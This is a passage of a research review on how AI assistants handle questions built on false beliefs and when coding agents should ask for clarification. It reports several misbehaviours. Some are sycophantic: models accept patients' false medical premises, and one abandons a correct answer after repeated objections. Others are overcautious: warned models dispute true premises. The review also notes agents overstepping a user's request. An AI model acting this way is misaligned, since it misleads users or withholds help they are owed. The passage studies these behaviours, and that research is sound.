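An assistant can ask "Were you thinking of Money Market Certificates?" after giving a correction that doesn't depend on the answer. Though phrased as a clarifying question, it shows the user where the mistake may have come from. McCoy notes that without it, someone who has confused whales with the sharks discussed a minute ago may protest that the expert just said whales had gills.

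ROMPER had to start from a description of what the user believed, and McCoy left the problem of obtaining that description to others.

### Plans that cannot work

Sometimes the facts in a request are right, but the user is wrong about what the request will achieve. Martha Pollack's main example in *A Model Of Plan Inference* is a user who wants to stop Tom from reading their mail file, and asks how to set its permissions so that only faculty members can read it. The user must believe that they can set the permissions this way, and that doing so will keep Tom out. The right reply depends on which of these beliefs are true.

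| Can the user set the permission? | Will it keep Tom out? | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The command to type |
| Yes | No, because Tom is the system manager | The command, with a warning that it won't stop Tom |
| No | It doesn't arise, but a password would work | Move the file into a password-protected directory |
| No | No, and nothing else will | There is no way to do either |

Earlier programs would have struggled with the second row because they assumed that users' beliefs about how actions work matched the programs' rules. Under those rules, setting the permission doesn't keep out a system manager, so the programs couldn't have recognised the user's plan as a plan.

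Pollack's program, SPIRIT, could attribute to the user a belief that differed from its own rules. Suppose a user asks how to limit a file to one group in order to keep out Tom, who is the system manager. SPIRIT's rule was that this limit keeps out everyone outside the group except the system manager. The program looked for a small change to the rule that would explain the question. Without the exception for the system manager, the user's plan made sense, so SPIRIT replied that "file permissions don't apply to the system manager". But the user might know the rule and not know who Tom is, in which case the useful reply was "he's the system manager". Both replies warn the user, but a user who gets the wrong one may still not understand what went wrong.

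SPIRIT handled only a few examples about email, but the problem it addressed remains. According to Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, 24 language models tested on 13,000 questions in 2025 couldn't reliably distinguish what someone believes from what is true.

Pollack also described requests that the answerer can't explain by assuming a small difference in beliefs. If someone says, "I want to talk to Kathy, so I need to find out how to stand on my head," the sensible reply is "Huh?" The mail question becomes just as baffling if both people know that Tom is on the faculty. In such cases the answerer has to ask, because it can't tell what belief to correct. But if someone who wants to talk to Kathy asks for the hospital's phone number after she has gone home, the answerer can see the mistake and point it out.

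### How often people ask such questions

Kaplan, McCoy and Pollack argued from examples, but later researchers measured how often questions contain false presuppositions. In *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) found them in 25% of the questions they collected from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The systems they tested were moderately good at identifying what a question presupposed but poor at judging whether it was true, largely because they had trouble finding relevant passages to check it against.

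Other estimates are lower. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, cite a 2021 finding by Kim and colleagues that 21% of natural questions contained false presuppositions. Wang and colleagues also labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI models, and found false presuppositions in about 13. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 21%, and it probably varies by subject. They expect it to be higher in medicine and law, where people often know little about what they are asking.

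Many tests contain a far higher proportion of questions that rest on a false belief, up to 100%, because their makers wanted to see how models handle them. Some makers also write the questions themselves. Syn-QA², for example, takes a fact from the public database Wikidata and swaps one name for another to produce two questions, one sound and one with a false assumption, that are otherwise worded the same.

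### Cancer patients' questions

*Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) began with 25 questions from CancerCare, a website for people affected by cancer. Three oncologists rated answers from three language models and from the site's medical social workers, without knowing who or what had written each one. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 4.13 out of 5 and the social workers 3.20. But the oncologists noticed that when a question rested on a mistake, the models often answered it without pointing out the mistake.

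Zhu and colleagues collected 994 myths about cancer treatment and had a language model write patients' questions based on them. In one question, the asker wants advice on social situations for an uncle with colorectal cancer who "believes he'll have to wear a colostomy bag forever". But surgeons can often reconnect the bowel, so the bag may be temporary. The model that wrote each question also answered it, and the researchers kept the questions whose answers didn't correct the mistake. After oncologists checked a balanced selection of these, 585 remained.

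On medical questions that rested on a patient's false belief, GPT-5 fully corrected the mistake 42.1% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 41.4%, Claude 4 Sonnet 40.0% and GPT-4o 5.8%. The models did worst on questions that assumed no treatment was possible or that a side effect was certain. A system in which several copies of GPT-4o played doctors discussing the case did worse than one copy alone. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the role-play made the models more likely to answer as if the patient's assumption were true.

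These rates don't show how often patients get uncorrected answers, because Zhu and colleagues chose questions that a model had already failed on and counted partial corrections as failures. GPT-4o graded the answers, and newer models have replaced all of those tested. The study is better evidence about which mistakes models miss. A patient who asks whether chemotherapy always fails in advanced lymphoma would probably be told that it doesn't. In the test question, the user writes that their 70-year-old mother won't get treatment because her lymphoma is advanced, and asks what to expect. A model can answer that with a page about palliative care without correcting the mistake.

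### Knowing the fact and accepting the premise

One reason a model that knows lymphoma is treatable would still write that page is that the question is about something else. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested the Italian model Minerva-7B on 25 facts, each in five framings, with the same question and the same request to correct errors every time. The model accepted a falsehood when the prompt took it for granted, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?", but not when the prompt openly asserted it and asked for the truth.

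A false or unsupported premise can also fill a gap that would otherwise have made the model stop. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) added unsupported claims to school math problems, with 150 problems in each condition. One problem was about money but gave no prices. When the added claim was that Wendi was born in Ohio, the model pointed out that the problem contained no financial information. When the claim was that Wendi sold each item for $3, the model calculated an answer of $42 and didn't question the price. The second claim was as unsupported as the first, but it supplied the price the model needed to finish.

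People also accept what a speaker takes for granted. The paper cites the philosopher David Lewis, who described in 1979 how listeners do this to keep a conversation going. Someone who hears "I have to pick up my sister" doesn't ask for proof that the sister exists. Similarly, $42 is a fair answer if the model reads the question as "suppose she sells them for $3 each." The models weren't told to check for false beliefs, so the experiment shows only what they overlook without that instruction.

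Zhu and colleagues relate the problem to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with a user's opinions. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* also uses sycophancy to explain why, in one study, GPT-4 and similar tools complied with requests that would produce false medical information, though they had the knowledge to object.

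If a model overlooks a false premise, it should correct the premise once its attention is on it and then stick to the correction, whereas a sycophantic model should give way to a user who insists. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) prints a conversation with a user who believes that swimming straight after eating causes dangerous cramps. The model corrects the user, maintains the correction through three rounds of objections, and then endorses the belief on the fifth turn. It had already given the right answer, so it can't have overlooked the mistake. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, describe an earlier study of single health questions in which models agreed with false claims more often when the question presupposed them more strongly. That also fits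 sycophancy, although a model might take a confident user as some evidence that the claim is true.

Models sometimes fail to detect that a question rests on a false belief. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested five small open models on 500 sound questions from CREPE and 500 with false presuppositions. Given one question of each kind, a measure based on the models' confidence in their answers picked out the one with the false presupposition 49% to 58% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound did little better, with scores from 43% to 67%. A classifier that read the models' internal activations reached 69% to 78%. The models therefore had some information about the premises that their confidence and direct answers didn't reflect, but too little to say that they knew which premises were false.

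### Correcting, repairing and asking

The clerk whose traveller asks for the gate of a 9:15 to Montreal that doesn't exist has four honest or nearly honest replies.

| Reply | What the clerk says | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the mistake | "There's no 9:15 to Montreal." | The clerk has no idea what the traveller had in mind, or nothing else will do. |
| Answer the repaired question | "Gate seven, at 8:50." | The slip makes no difference to the traveller. |
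| Do both | "There's no 9:15, but the 8:50 leaves from gate seven." | One repair is much likelier than the others. |
| Correct and ask | "There's no 9:15. Do you want the 8:50, or the 9:15 to Ottawa?" | Two or more repairs are about equally likely. |

The second reply is risky because the traveller may miss the change. Someone who notices only "gate seven" will turn up there at ten past nine. This kind of reply is best kept for trivial slips, such as a misspelt name, where a correction would be pedantic.

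For most mistakes, it usually makes sense to correct the false belief and also answer the request. *PreWoMe* (2023), a method for getting language models to check what a question assumes, uses the example of a question that asks when, before the First World War, the Great Depression began. The model lists the assumptions and identifies the one about the war as false. The method then instructs it to correct that assumption and answer on the corrected one. The user learns that the Depression came after the war and began in 1929. In the colostomy case, a correction alone would be rather cold. A better reply says that the bag may well be temporary, then gives the advice on social situations, which the uncle will need for as long as he has it.

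Asking is worthwhile when the possible repairs to the request lead to different answers, which is van Beek and Cohen's rule for any clarifying question. But the assistant should correct the false belief first. If the clerk asks only "Do you mean this morning?", the traveller will go on believing there is a 9:15. The clerk can rule out that train before knowing which one the traveller needs.

Kaplan's method also determines how much to correct. CO-OP reported the broadest failure because the narrower ones follow from it. If a database has no projects in mass storage, for example, it also has no active projects there and no sponsors of them. A user who hears only that there are no *active* projects may go looking for old ones.

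### Corrections nobody needed

An assistant that checks every premise will sometimes dispute a true one. Zhu and colleagues measured this with 150 questions that models had flagged as containing a false presupposition but oncologists had judged free of one. They automatically generated a prompt that warned the model about mistaken assumptions. They also added another model as a monitor to a team of models acting as doctors.

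| System | Mistaken questions corrected | Sound questions left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the warning | 88% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 88% |
| GPT-4o with the warning | 68% | 59% |
| Team of GPT-4o "doctors" | 2% | 90% |
| The same team with a monitor | 81% | 35% |

The paper's abstract reports an 80% correction rate alongside false alarms on 41% of sound questions, but no single table row contains both figures. The warning also lowered Gemini's scores by 4 to 10 points on each of five ordinary medical tests.

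The warning's value depends on how common mistaken questions are. Suppose 13 in 100 are mistaken, as in Wang and colleagues' sample. With the warning, Gemini would catch about 6 more mistakes but wrongly dispute about 24 sound questions. So the warning is worthwhile only if letting a mistake pass is more than four times as bad as a needless correction. That is surely true for a family that thinks lymphoma can't be treated, but probably not for someone curious about why the sky is blue. The calculation is rough, because both sets of questions were harder than the ones people ordinarily ask. In particular, a model had already flagged the cleared questions as suspicious.

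Wang and colleagues compared several methods on Cancer-Myth, CREPE and two other datasets, scoring each reply from 1 to 5. Methods that did better on questions that rest on a false belief generally did worse on sound questions. When the mistaken questions were weighted at 13%, simply answering scored best, and having the model look for false presuppositions first scored worst on every dataset. They counted a missed mistake and a needless correction as equally bad, which favours simply answering.

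They traced the problem to the step that checks each premise. Tested on premises already known to be true or false, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 94% of the false ones in the Wikidata questions and accepted 76% of the true ones. For the cancer questions, it rejected 96% of the false premises but accepted only 31% of the true ones. The models tended to reject whatever they couldn't confirm. CO-OP could do that because its database was meant to be complete, so a course missing from it hadn't run. But when a search finds no page confirming a patient's account of their own treatment, that is little evidence that the account is false.

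Wagner found the same pattern with smaller models. When told to check a question's premise, a model challenged false premises but also 57% of sound ones. When a classifier that read the model's activations chose which questions got the instruction, the share of justified challenges tripled. The premise check seems to work much better when something other than the model decides where to apply it.

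### When the assistant may be wrong

A program that corrects a user's belief assumes that its own is right. McCoy built this assumption into ROMPER, which treated any disagreement with the user as the user's error. Pollack also made the assumption and thought it reasonable for a program that answers questions about a system it knows well. But she said a more general conversational system would have to give it up, and sometimes change its own beliefs when it found that a user disagreed.

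A clerk with last month's timetable would deny that there is a 9:15 if the railway had just added one. A language model is in the same position when a user mentions something that happened after its training data ends. Kaplan's wording, "I don't know of any projects in mass storage", suits such cases because it stays true if the database is incomplete, and a user who knows of such a project can see that the database is missing it. "I can't find a 9:15 in the March timetable" is even more useful to the traveller because it shows what to check.

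Experts dispute some premises. For example, someone may ask why a rise in the minimum wage led to so many job losses, when economists disagree about how many jobs such increases eliminate. An assistant would take a side by either listing reasons or replying "it didn't". It can instead say that findings on the losses differ, then give the explanations proposed in studies that found them. This answers the question and lets the person see that the premise is open to doubt.

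When the assistant can't check a premise, it can similarly give a conditional answer. In "If she sells them for $3 each, she makes $42," the assistant uses Wendi's price without claiming that it is right. The medical questions often need this kind of answer, because what is true in general may not be true of a particular patient. One patient in Zhu and colleagues' set has heard that their bladder cancer requires immediate surgery, and asks how to speed up recovery. That cancer has other treatments, so the premise is false as a general rule, but it may be true of this patient, whose surgeon has seen the scans. The assistant can explain how people recover from the operation, mention that some patients have other options, and suggest asking the surgeon whether they apply.

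## Whether asking improves the result

To test whether clarifying questions improve results, researchers need requests they know are incomplete and results they can check. Software offers both, because programmers report bugs and request features as "issues" on GitHub, a code-sharing website, and a proposed fix can be checked with the project's tests. Many experiments therefore compare coding agents that ask about an incomplete issue with agents that have to guess.

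### Software issues with the details removed

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, started from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues, drawn from 12 Python projects, that human annotators had judged complete enough to solve. GPT-4o summarised each issue, with instructions to convey the general problem but leave out so much that a coding agent couldn't solve it. For example, one summary described a method failing on byte strings in Python 3 but didn't name the method.

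The agents worked under three conditions:

- **Full:** the agent had the original issue and the developers' discussion of it, and could not ask questions.
- **Hidden:** the agent had only the summary and could not ask questions.
- **Interaction:** the agent had the summary and could question a simulated user up to three times. GPT-4o played the user, with access to the original issue, the discussion and a list of the files that needed changing. If these didn't contain the answer, it replied that it didn't have that information.

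All six models solved significantly more issues when they could ask than when they had to guess, but significantly fewer than when they had the full issue. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many issues by asking as it did with the full text. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. Qwen 3 Coder asked questions only after the researchers added a compulsory stage for them.

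These percentages somewhat overstate the benefit of asking, because an agent that guesses also solves some issues. Suppose an agent solves 40 issues when it has the full text, 20 when it guesses and 32 when it asks. Asking brings it to 80% of its full-text score, but recovers only 12 of the 20 issues it lost by guessing.

Asking didn't save the agents any work either. Claude Sonnet 4 took about 65 steps per issue when it guessed and 75 when it asked. Some answers also included information that a person reporting a fault might not know, such as the names of the files to change. Sonnet 4 got file names in 12% of issues, and solved 67% of those compared with 61% of the rest. Sonnet 3.5 got them in only 9% of issues, and solved 60% of those compared with 38% of the rest.

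### Telling complete issues from incomplete ones

In the Interaction condition, the prompt told the agent that the user had hidden some helpful details and that it should ask for them. Without that prompt, the agents guessed on most issues. The experiment therefore measured how much the answers helped, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether agents would ask at the right time.

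Each agent received either a full issue or a summary, chosen at random, and one of three prompts. The neutral prompt told the agent to ask if anything was unclear. The strongest told it that success depended on having every relevant detail. The table shows how often each agent asked.

| Model | Neutral prompt: incomplete issues | Neutral prompt: full issues | Strong prompt: incomplete issues | Strong prompt: full issues |
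|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the Claude Sonnet models distinguished the two kinds of issue well. Sonnet 4 was right 89% of the time with the strong prompt, and Sonnet 3.5 84% of the time with the middle one. The strong prompt made Llama ask about nearly everything but, oddly, made DeepSeek almost stop asking.

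This was an easy version of the problem, since a short summary looks quite different from a detailed issue. But the study included only questions from an agent's first three turns, so an agent that read the code first and asked later would have counted as not asking. All six models are also more than a year old.

### Separating the noticing from the coding

A coding agent working on a fix may not consider what information it lacks. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) added a second agent that checks the work so far for signs of missing information while the main agent explores and edits the code. On incomplete versions of the SWE-bench Verified issues, this pair solved 69.4% using Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask questions.

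*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post for programmers, reports that Claude solved 54.8% of the issues in the study when it couldn't ask and 70.4% when it had the full text. The pair therefore recovered nearly all of the loss, and the single agent about two fifths of it. The pair asked questions on 69% of the issues, averaging three on each. It solved 77% of the others, and an agent that couldn't ask solved almost exactly the same share of them. So the issues where the pair didn't ask seem to be mostly ones where a question wouldn't have helped.

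With a different model, Kimi K2.6, the pair also solved 69.4% of the issues, but it asked questions on 87% of them and averaged 8.7 questions. The score is the same because the test doesn't penalize needless questions.

An agent that times its questions well on these issues may still miss gaps elsewhere. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that methods that let the model decide whether to ask, including Edwards and Schuster's, often miss necessary questions. Its method looks for many possible questions, then filters out the unnecessary ones. On Fang and colleagues' programming tasks, it beat the alternatives with all four agents tested.

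### Which missing details hurt most

Some answers help an agent far more than others. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tried to measure the difference. They read annotators' complaints about 112 badly incomplete issues and sorted the missing details into six kinds. GPT-5 then rewrote the 500 complete issues, leaving out one to three kinds of detail at a time, and a coding agent attempted 700 of the rewritten issues without asking questions. It succeeded on 23.7%, compared with 43.8% on the full versions.

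To estimate how much each kind of detail contributed to success, they trained a model to predict success from the kinds present and calculated a Shapley value for each. This value is the average change in the prediction when that kind of detail is added, taken over the possible combinations of the others.

| Kind of detail | What might be missing | Share of total influence |
|---|---|---|
| Error information | The error message, or the place where the code crashes | 34% |
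| Implementation details | Which function to change, and how | 18% |
| Version and environment | The version of Python or of another program | 16% |
| Steps to reproduce the fault | A short script that triggers it | 14% |
| Expected behaviour | What the code should do instead | 11% |
| External references | The contents of a linked document | 7% |

The order is tentative because the margins of error overlap, but it makes sense for an error message to come first, since it often points to the faulty file. The paper also argues that the details people most often leave out are not the ones that matter most. This is harder to assess because, according to the text, 65% of the 112 issues lacked the expected behaviour and 33% lacked error information, while one of the paper's tables reverses these figures.

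### Questions a user can answer

A question about an important detail is useless if the user doesn't know the answer. The same researchers had GPT-5 and a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, write questions about the incomplete issues. They counted a question as answerable if the answer was in the original issue but not in the rewritten one. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see or copy, such as "Share the stack trace" (the list of function calls that led to a crash). A person reporting a fault is unlikely to know the answer to a question about the program's inner workings, such as "What is the middleware execution order?"

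As the number of questions rose, the share that users could answer fell and the agent's success levelled off. The researchers therefore trained CLARITI, a small model that only writes questions. They rewarded it for questions that were specific to the issue, not already answered in it, answerable by the user, and about influential kinds of detail.

The table sets their results on 250 issues beside those of Edwards and Schuster. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

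| Who asked | Solved by guessing | Solved after asking | Solved with full issue | Share of loss recovered | Questions per extra issue solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 22.4% | 29.6% | 41.6% | 38% | 72 |
| GPT-5 | 22.4% | 35.6% | 41.6% | 69% | 39 |
| CLARITI | 22.4% | 36.8% | 41.6% | 75% | 21 |
| Edwards and Schuster's pair | 54.8% | 69.4% | 70.4% | 94% | 14 |

CLARITI solved three more issues than GPT-5 out of 250, a difference that could easily be chance. Its real advantage is that it asked fewer questions, 3.0 per issue compared with GPT-5's 5.1. About a quarter of its questions were about error information, compared with a tenth of GPT-5's.

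The researchers also claim that unanswerable questions make results worse by cluttering the agent's context. Their evidence is that CLARITI solved only 24.4% of issues when they trained it without the reward for answerable questions. But the share of its questions that users could answer fell only from 37% to 34%, and GPT-5 nano solved 29.6% of issues with the same share of answerable questions. Something else must explain at least part of the drop in CLARITI's solve rate.

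### When the answer arrives

An answer may be worth less if it comes after the agent has built on a wrong guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* without relying on agents to ask. They took 84 incomplete tasks and inserted the missing fact as a user message, such as "By the way, I should have mentioned: the target format is CSV, not JSON." The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the agent typically needed with complete instructions.

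The missing fact could be the goal (what to produce), an input (which data to use), a constraint (a rule or limit) or context. The table shows the percentage chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded. The tool-use tasks, in which agents call online services, come from the MCP-Atlas benchmark, and the code-repair tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro.

| Missing fact | Tasks | Never told | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Told at the start |
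|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Tool use | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| Goal | Code repair | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| Input | Tool use | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| Input | Code repair | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |
| Constraint | Tool use | 12 | 17 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| Constraint | Code repair | 56 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 81 |
| Context | Tool use | 60 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
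| Context | Code repair | 75 | 92 | 92 | 67 | 92 | 92 | 67 |

The benefit of learning the goal falls most steeply in the tool-use tasks, where nearly all of it is gone by the halfway point. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% of the way through is the first or second action. An agent that starts with the wrong online service has little time to recover. In code repair, the benefit fades much more slowly.

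The benefit of learning an input falls gradually in both sets of tasks, as does the benefit of learning a constraint in code repair. The tool-use tasks can't be used to measure the benefit of learning a constraint, because agents did no better when they had the constraints from the start. The context figures come from very few tasks, and in code repair the agents did worse with complete instructions than with incomplete ones, probably by chance. On a third benchmark, which simulates office work, agents failed most tasks even with complete instructions, and there was no clear curve.

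Gulati and colleagues state in their summary that a clarification after the midpoint of a task leaves an agent worse off than never asking. Their results support this for missing inputs in the tool-use tasks, where agents succeeded 25% of the time when given the input 90% of the way through and 33% of the time when never given it. In code repair, agents told at 90% did better than agents never told, whichever fact was missing. Most of the curves are based on between 12 and 31 combinations of task and model, so a difference of a few points means little.

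When agents chose when to ask, they asked later than was best according to the goal curve. In 100 sessions each on the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude completed 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 only 3%, so asking more often and a little earlier was not enough to succeed.

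### Measuring the quality of a question

In a coding task, it is hard to judge a question except by whether the fix worked. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of Battleship in which each question can be scored directly. A "captain" looks for ships hidden on an 8-by-8 board and, before each shot, may ask a yes-or-no question of a "spotter" who can see the ships. Each game allows up to 15 questions and 40 shots. The researchers recorded 126 games between 42 people, then had language models play on the same boards.

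They scored a question by its expected information gain, in three steps:

1. A program samples many boards that fit everything the captain knows so far.
2. It translates the question into a short piece of code and runs it on each board. The weighted share of boards that give "yes" is p.
3. It allows for a spotter who is wrong one time in ten. The gain is H(0.1 + 0.8p) − H(0.1), where H(x) is the entropy, in bits, of an event with probability x.

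A question that splits the boards evenly scores 0.53 bits, the maximum. A question with a 10% chance of a "yes" scores 0.21, and a question whose answer the captain could already work out scores 0.

Llama 4 Scout, a fairly small model, wasted 18.5% of its questions on things it could already have worked out, and GPT-4o wasted 14.6%. People and GPT-5 rarely did this. They also asked only about eight questions per game, compared with 14 or 15 for the weaker models, and saved some for later turns.

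Having a model write up to ten questions and ask the one with the highest score almost eliminated wasted questions, but the shooting accuracy of Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o rose by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Better questions helped little because the models didn't use the answers well. When a program also chose the shots and decided when to ask, Llama's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.76, and its win rate against people rose from 8% to 82%.

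In a similar case from Ambig-SWE, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 got almost the same amount of information from the simulated user, by the researchers' measure, but Sonnet solved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku solved 26.8%.

The comparison with people needs some care because a "win" meant sinking the ships in fewer shots than someone else had needed on the same board, and questions didn't count as shots. The people were also paid volunteers, and *Teaching AI agents to ask better questions by playing “Battleship”* (2026), an article from MIT's computer science department (EECS), quotes one of the researchers as saying that expert players are still hard for any model to beat. Among the human pairs, those who asked more questions tended to shoot better, though this may be because more careful players do both.

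### What simulated users and deleted details leave out

Except in the human games, a language model or a prepared message answered the questions in these experiments. A simulated user has the whole answer ready, replies at once and never gets tired or irritated. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, using the same agent. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong.

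Results also depend on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), replacing one Claude model with another as the simulated user changed the success rate of a GPT-4o agent by nearly 9 points. That is about as large as the advantage of Edwards and Schuster's pair over a single agent. The pair may still be better, since a different simulated user would probably affect both, but the 69.4% depends partly on the model that answered the questions.

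A simulated user may be less helpful than a programmer when the original issue doesn't include a test's output, because the programmer could run the test and paste in the result, while the simulated user has no way to supply it.

The researchers also made the requests incomplete by deleting information from them, so most gaps had a definite answer that the user already knew. Real users may not have decided what they want, or may not know how to say it, like the researchers in Wen and colleagues' study who didn't know the technical term they needed. Ambig-SWE's summaries also left out more code and error messages than naturally incomplete issues do.

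Asking can improve results more when an experimenter has removed more information from the request. *ClarEval* (2026) uses programming problems with vague wording, such as "organize" where the user wants a list sorted in a particular order. According to the blog post on coding agents, success fell from 89% on the clarified problems to 9% on the vague ones. This 80-point gap mostly reflects how the problems were built, so it is a poor guide to how much questions would help with ordinary requests.

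Most of the studies also compare asking with a guess that the user never gets to correct. In the REVOIR tests, questions were less necessary when the user could correct the assistant. The coding experiments don't show how much of their gain would remain if the agent that didn't ask had stated its assumptions or shown the user a first version.

### Evidence from real users

None of the coding experiments above had real users answer an agent's questions about their own work. Missing information should still lower success with real users, and supplying it should still help, because neither effect depends on who supplies the answer. The size of the gain may differ, since people can misunderstand a question, answer it wrongly or leave it unanswered.

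Some researchers have begun to work with real people. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants sent a request to an assistant, and some answered two clarifying questions before seeing a response. Participants then marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and rated their confidence in using the response. The response was prepared in advance, so the experiment is better suited to showing how questions affect people's judgement of an answer than whether an assistant can use their replies well.

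Recorded sessions can also bring tests closer to real use. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) builds simulated users from 89 real conversations with coding agents. It models what each person wanted and the conditions under which each wish came up, so its users don't start with a complete specification. In a comparison of five models as coding agents, the best model depended on how the simulated users specified and developed what they wanted. Sixteen people also replayed their own past sessions with other agents, and 14 of them changed their ranking of the agents.

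## How much asking users will accept

Deciding whether a question is worth asking requires a number for the burden it puts on the user, and researchers have mostly picked that number for convenience. Real users need time to read and answer a question, and may have to drop something else. Studies of real users have measured parts of this burden, usually one at a time.

### Questions and interruptions in Claude Code

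Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Across 500,000 interactive sessions, it compares how often Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification with how often users interrupted it. Both happened more on complex tasks, but Claude Code's questions increased faster. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more than twice as often as users interrupted it.

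When a user interrupts an agent, something is usually going wrong. In a session from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of real coding sessions, a user asked for a change to a README file, but the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

Anthropic also had a Claude model read 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns and group the reasons for them. The table gives the five most common for each.

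| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
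| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were about a vague or incomplete request. An agent may also stop because it needs a password, even when it knows exactly what the user wants. In almost a third of interruptions, users supplied context or corrections, some of which the agent might have obtained by asking first.

Anthropic warned against reading too much into the comparison. The agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and features such as plan mode may account for some of its stops. Claude classified the sessions, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them to check its work. The logs also don't show whether users were glad to be asked a question or annoyed by it.

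People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic concluded that, with experience, people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some of the change is people adjusting a setting. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who dislike the tool tend to leave before their 750th session. Even if experienced users do want fewer permission prompts, they may still want the agent to ask what they mean.

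### Approving an action and answering a question

Suppose an agent is buying a train ticket with someone's credit card. It could ask, "Monday or Tuesday?" Only the traveller knows the answer, and it changes which ticket the agent buys. If the agent instead chooses a ticket and then asks, "Charge $84 to this card?", the traveller will nearly always say yes, and can't tell from the question whether the ticket is for the wrong day.

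Coding agents constantly ask for permission to run commands and change files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts, and over time many stopped paying close attention to what they were approving, which the company calls approval fatigue. By August 2026, the figure had reached 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. A plan shows how the agent has understood the request, so the user has something to disagree with.

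A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore prompted 1,053 paid testers to approve a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session, and only 13.6% refused. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that people check badly, because it was explaining why an automated check would now replace most prompts.

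In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without a close look more often than those who didn't.

Part of the problem is that approval prompts tell users so little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of those, the user had approved everything automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the script do whatever it contains.

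One remedy is to ask for permission less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sealed-off workspace cut its permission prompts by 84%. Tools could also learn from past approvals which actions a user accepts, but Salerno, Gao and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may be tired or short of time. They also want tools to let users reject one action without rejecting the whole approach, because a bare "no" doesn't make clear which the user means.

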